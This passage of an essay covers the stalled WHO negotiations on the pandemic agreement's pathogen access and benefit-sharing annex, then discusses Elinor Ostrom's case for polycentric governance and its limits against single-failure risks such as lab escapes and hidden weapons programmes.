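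More than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. The EU and other rich countries object that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and encourage scientists to avoid the system. That risk is real, but if obligations began only once a product was on sale, poorer countries could again be among the last to receive it.

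Samples also give a country less bargaining power than they once did. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine without a sample, within two days of the virus's genetic sequence appearing online. Pakistan's delegation replied in November that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). It argued that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return.

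Governments missed their May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reports that in November they reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027. Even if they succeed, the agreement will have taken well over five years before countries can sign it. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, is also no longer a WHO member.

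Supervision would also be weak. Countries mostly assess their own pandemic readiness, in reports that are easy to manipulate. The outside evaluations that might correct these reports are voluntary, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*. The agreement has no penalty for a government that hides an outbreak. The contracts could at least bind the companies that signed them, including American ones, so they may be the agreement's strongest form of enforcement.

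### Ostrom's case for many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, thought it was a mistake to wait for a single global solution. Her research showed that people often manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems well without a central authority. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter, and everyone could check whether their neighbours were following it.

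In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom applied this idea to climate change. She recommended a "polycentric" system, in which cities, regions, countries and international bodies each make rules, with no single authority in charge. Cutting emissions often brings local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, so many communities have reasons to act before a global treaty exists. People who deal with each other regularly can build trust, and different places can try different policies and copy the ones that work. Ostrom acknowledged that factories might move to places with weaker rules, that some participants would exaggerate their cuts, and that others would free ride.

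Having many centres also limits the damage from a bad decision and gives nobody control over everyone else. If one country in a hundred ignores a climate policy, the world may lose about 1 per cent of the benefit. But if each of 193 countries had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting a deadly virus escape, there would be only a 14 per cent chance that none did.

Ostrom's approach is weakest against dangers like this, where one failure is enough and people get no chance to learn from it. It also does little about secret weapons programmes, because a government can hide a laboratory, whereas the villagers of Törbel could count one another's cows. Overlapping inspections would help uncover such programmes. If two agencies each independently had a 90 per cent chance of finding a forbidden laboratory, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one found it. But neither agency could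 close the laboratory if it belonged to a nuclear power.
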